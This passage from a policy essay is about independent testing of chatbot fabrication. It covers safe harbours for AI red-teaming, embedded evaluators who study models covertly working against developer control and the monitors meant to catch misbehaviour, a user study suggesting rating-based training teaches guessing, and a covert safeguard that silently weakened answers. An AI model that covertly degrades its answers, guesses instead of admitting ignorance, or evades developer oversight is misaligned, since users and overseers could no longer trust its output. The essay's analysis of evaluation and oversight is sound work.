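Asking a chatbot when a footbridge opened is ordinary use and carries almost no risk. The risk grows when testers send thousands of automated prompts, try to get around a safeguard, or publish results that embarrass the company. For example, the film artist Reid Southen posted pictures from the image generator Midjourney that closely copied film stills. He said that Midjourney then banned him, and banned him again when he opened new accounts to continue.

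Testers in the United States also have to consider the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorized access to computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. It is often unclear whether either law covers a particular chatbot test, and that uncertainty alone may deter testers who don't have a lawyer.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. It has two parts:

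- **A legal safe harbour.** The company promises not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow its rules for reporting problems.
- **A technical safe harbour.** The company promises not to suspend their accounts for that research. Independent bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance, or the company could offer a proper appeal.

More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea. The obvious objection is that anyone caught misusing a chatbot could claim to be a researcher. Vetting people in advance would prevent much of this, but it works better for academics than for a user who has just found a false story about herself.

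*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) goes further. It proposes standard forms for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of all kinds of flaws and protect the people who send them, and a shared centre that passes each report to every developer the flaw may affect. Such a centre would work well for reports of fabrication because different models often fail on the same question, as all three chatbots did on PGGB.

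Progress on legal protection for researchers has been patchy. OpenAI extended its protection to some academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the 2024 proposal. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt AI safety research from the ban on breaking digital locks, reasoning that the researchers' problems came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes for companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any company can adopt. Companies can choose whether to offer these protections, so a tester planning anything beyond ordinary questions should read the company's terms first.

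### Evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting selected outsiders work inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it would give "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

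Six people from METR have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, according to Dmytro Sizov's Ukrainian-language report *Anthropic allows independent researchers to look under the hood with employee-level access* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

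Readers may still see little of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. That right was broader than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier, though the assessment may have had its own terms. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could have helped other AI developers. METR was able to say so and published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

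OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organizations, which publish independently, although the company can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI set out for assessors in September included time to fix findings before publication. A delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a fabrication rate, because knowing that a chatbot invents birthdays doesn't help anyone attack it.

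*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the detailed terms that Apollo Research, one of the four, has agreed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

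None of the evaluators has announced a plan to measure factual fabrication:

| Evaluator | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the monitors meant to catch it |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developer's control |
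| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* comes closest, because it includes deception. But deception usually means that a model misrepresents information it has, and a model that invents Kalai's birthday may never have learned the real date. The six-week review might therefore find no deception in a model that fabricates constantly.

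Insiders may still find fabrication while looking for something else. In tests for chemical weapons risk, experts noticed that Mythos 5 presented quantities with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or invented them. The experts could tell which only by working out the quantities again. Anthropic published this observation. Ordinary users would have had little chance of discovering it, because Fable 5, the public version of the same model, has filters that block many questions about chemistry.

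The companies' priorities are defensible. A model that escapes its developer's control could do far more damage than one that gets a birthday wrong, and six people can't examine everything. But given these priorities, no one should expect embedded evaluators to replace the lay checks that refusals have removed.

They may also get less access than they hoped. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz agrees, but is still glad OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to.

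By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterization. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) had said that Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly was essential. Without that right, readers might have mistaken a narrow assessment for a broad one.

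More access doesn't make a test easier for others to check. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, points out that evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests. Outsiders can repeat a test of the birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gives if they have the model's weights, but they can't repeat METR's work at Anthropic.

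### How people respond to refusals

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, published in September 2026, reports a study of 599 American adults. Each person saw what looked like a live chatbot replying to 18 general-knowledge questions, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had written the replies beforehand. The researchers had asked the models for one correct and one false answer to each question, and had checked both.

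One group saw no refusals. The other four groups saw two or four refusals, with or without a reason. A refusal without a reason read "I'm unable to answer that question." Refusals with a reason added that the chatbot had not found enough relevant information or had found conflicting information. In every group, half of the answers the chatbot did give were correct and half were false.

People rated their satisfaction with each reply from 1 to 5. They liked correct answers best, then false ones, then refusals, even though they rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the correct ones.

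| | Two refusals in 18 | Four refusals in 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with a refusal, no reason given | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Satisfaction with a refusal, reason given | 1.91 | 1.41 |

It clearly helped to give a reason when refusals were rare, but the smaller improvement when they were common could be due to chance. Even with rare, explained refusals, satisfaction across all 18 replies averaged 3.21, slightly lower than the 3.38 in the group without refusals.

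The researchers conclude that training a model on user ratings can teach it to guess, because people may prefer a wrong answer to an honest "I don't know".

Refusals did not make people trust the chatbot's other answers more, since perceived accuracy was about the same in all five groups. This is mildly reassuring given the worry that refusals create a false sense of safety. People in this experiment were right not to treat refusals as a sign of accuracy, because the chatbot that refused was no more accurate when it answered. The experiment therefore can't show whether people would notice if a chatbot declined the questions it was likely to get wrong.

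It also leaves out the refusals that matter most here, those that cite privacy, copyright or safety. All of the stated reasons concerned missing or conflicting information. It is still unknown whether people mistake a privacy rule for ignorance, or the reverse. Most participants also used AI tools at least a few times a week, so people who rarely use chatbots may respond differently.

### Saying which kind of refusal it is

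Developers could most easily disclose whether a rule forbids an answer or the model lacks it. *Silenced by Design* (El Touny, 2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot refused to summarize two published works about the use of AI in the Gaza war. Copilot cited "blocked content" and explained further only when El Touny asked. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok summarized both works. The paper uses a classification that separates refusals where the model "should not" answer from those where it "cannot", and a chatbot could tell users which kind they are getting.

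A developer can easily disclose the reason for a refusal when a filter blocks the answer, because the software can report which rule it applied. This is harder when the model learned to refuse in training, because the model generates the explanation and may make it up. The developer would have to test how often the stated reason is right, perhaps with matched questions about real and invented people.

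Refusals can also compromise privacy. A message that the chatbot has someone's address but may not share it confirms that the address is there to extract. A better notice would state that a privacy rule prevents an answer, and that the same notice appears whether or not the model has the information. Users would then know that they can't infer from the refusal what the model would have made up.

### Disclosing silent changes

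A hidden change to an answer is worse for testers than a refusal, because they don't know it has happened. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard that made it less effective at helping people build leading AI models. Anthropic wrote in the original system card that this safeguard would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). A person could therefore mistake a deliberately weakened answer for the best the model could do.

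Anthropic confirmed the policy and reversed it within days. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman (2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Flagged requests now get the same visible treatment as Fable 5's other blocked questions, and the revised system card records the change.

Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and it applied to requests for AI development work, not questions about birthdays or songs, so the episode is not evidence that Claude hid fabrications. But a tester who encountered a similar safeguard on factual questions would have recorded the weakened answers as ordinary ones and attributed any errors to gaps in the model's knowledge.

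Developers could keep a public log of such changes, giving the date, the product, the subject and whether the change blocks, weakens or reroutes answers. The log should not name people who have asked for a block, since that would draw attention to the story they want to stop. A developer could instead report that it had blocked six names after complaints, which would have explained much of the confusion over David Mayer.

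The drawback of disclosure is that people who want to get around a safeguard would learn where it is. Anthropic originally argued that enforcing its rule through the model avoided helping the developers most willing to break its terms. This argument is serious when the safeguard concerns weapons or hacking, and in those cases the log could be vague about how a filter works. It hardly applies to a rule about song lyrics, which any user can discover by asking for a song.

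### Publishing fabrication rates behind refusals

The most useful disclosure would be how often the model fabricates on refused subjects when nothing stops it from answering. In the earlier example of 200 questions, the filter blocked 140 replies, so the error rate could be anywhere from 15% to 85%. If the developer disclosed that 70 of the blocked replies were wrong, adding them to the 30 wrong replies that weren't blocked would give an error rate of (30 + 70)/200, or 50%.

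Developers already do similar tests for other purposes. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, and Anthropic chooses for each test whether to run the version with new safeguards or the one without. Those safeguards cover subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, so removing them would not stop refusals about privacy or lyrics that the model learned in training. To test without those refusals, a developer would need something like the "helpful-only" version that Anthropic used in its tests of weapons risk, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests.

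Such a version is an imperfect substitute for the released model. Anthropic used an earlier snapshot and expected its relevant abilities to be broadly similar, but did not compare the two directly. Even this version sometimes considered refusing. A developer that published a fabrication rate measured with such a version would have to report these differences and test both versions on questions the released model answers.

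The developer can run the test without putting anyone at risk. To test privacy refusals, it could ask about volunteers, long-dead people and people who do not exist. To test lyrics refusals, it could compare the output with licensed texts and publish only the share of invented lines. The developer should report the number of questions, the share the public product refused, and the shares of unfiltered replies that were right, wrong or abstentions.

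Developers would have two good reasons to hesitate to publish a rate. A high rate would bring bad press, especially if competitors published nothing, so it would be fairer for several companies to start together. A person suing over a crime the chatbot invented might also cite the rate as proof that the company knew about the problem. But general warnings about errors helped OpenAI defeat Walters's claim, and a published rate would be a more informative warning than "ChatGPT can make mistakes".

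### A supervised route for researchers

Outsiders will reasonably want to check a rate that a company measured itself. Developers could let approved researchers use a version of the model without the privacy or copyright rule, on the company's servers and with a record of every prompt. Anthropic already offers similar selective access, giving a small number of vetted partners Mythos 5 without some of Fable 5's safeguards. When it released the two models, it was also planning a similar programme for biologists.

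A programme to test for fabrication could, unlike the public app, check volunteers' identities and let them ask only about themselves. Volunteers would mark the replies, as Monperrus did, and could decide which examples to make public.

The company would have to pay for identity checks, security and staff. It would also have to handle replies that mention other people, since a false biography may include an invented crime by the subject's real brother. Reviewers could remove such details before publication without changing the counts.

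The company should not choose all the researchers, because it might choose sympathetic ones. A university or another independent body could choose researchers, much as Longpre and colleagues proposed for protecting accounts. The agreement should let the company remove personal data and ask for a short, fixed delay to correct a harmful answer, but not withhold the fabrication rate. The agreement should also include speakers of smaller languages, who would otherwise depend on tests written in English.
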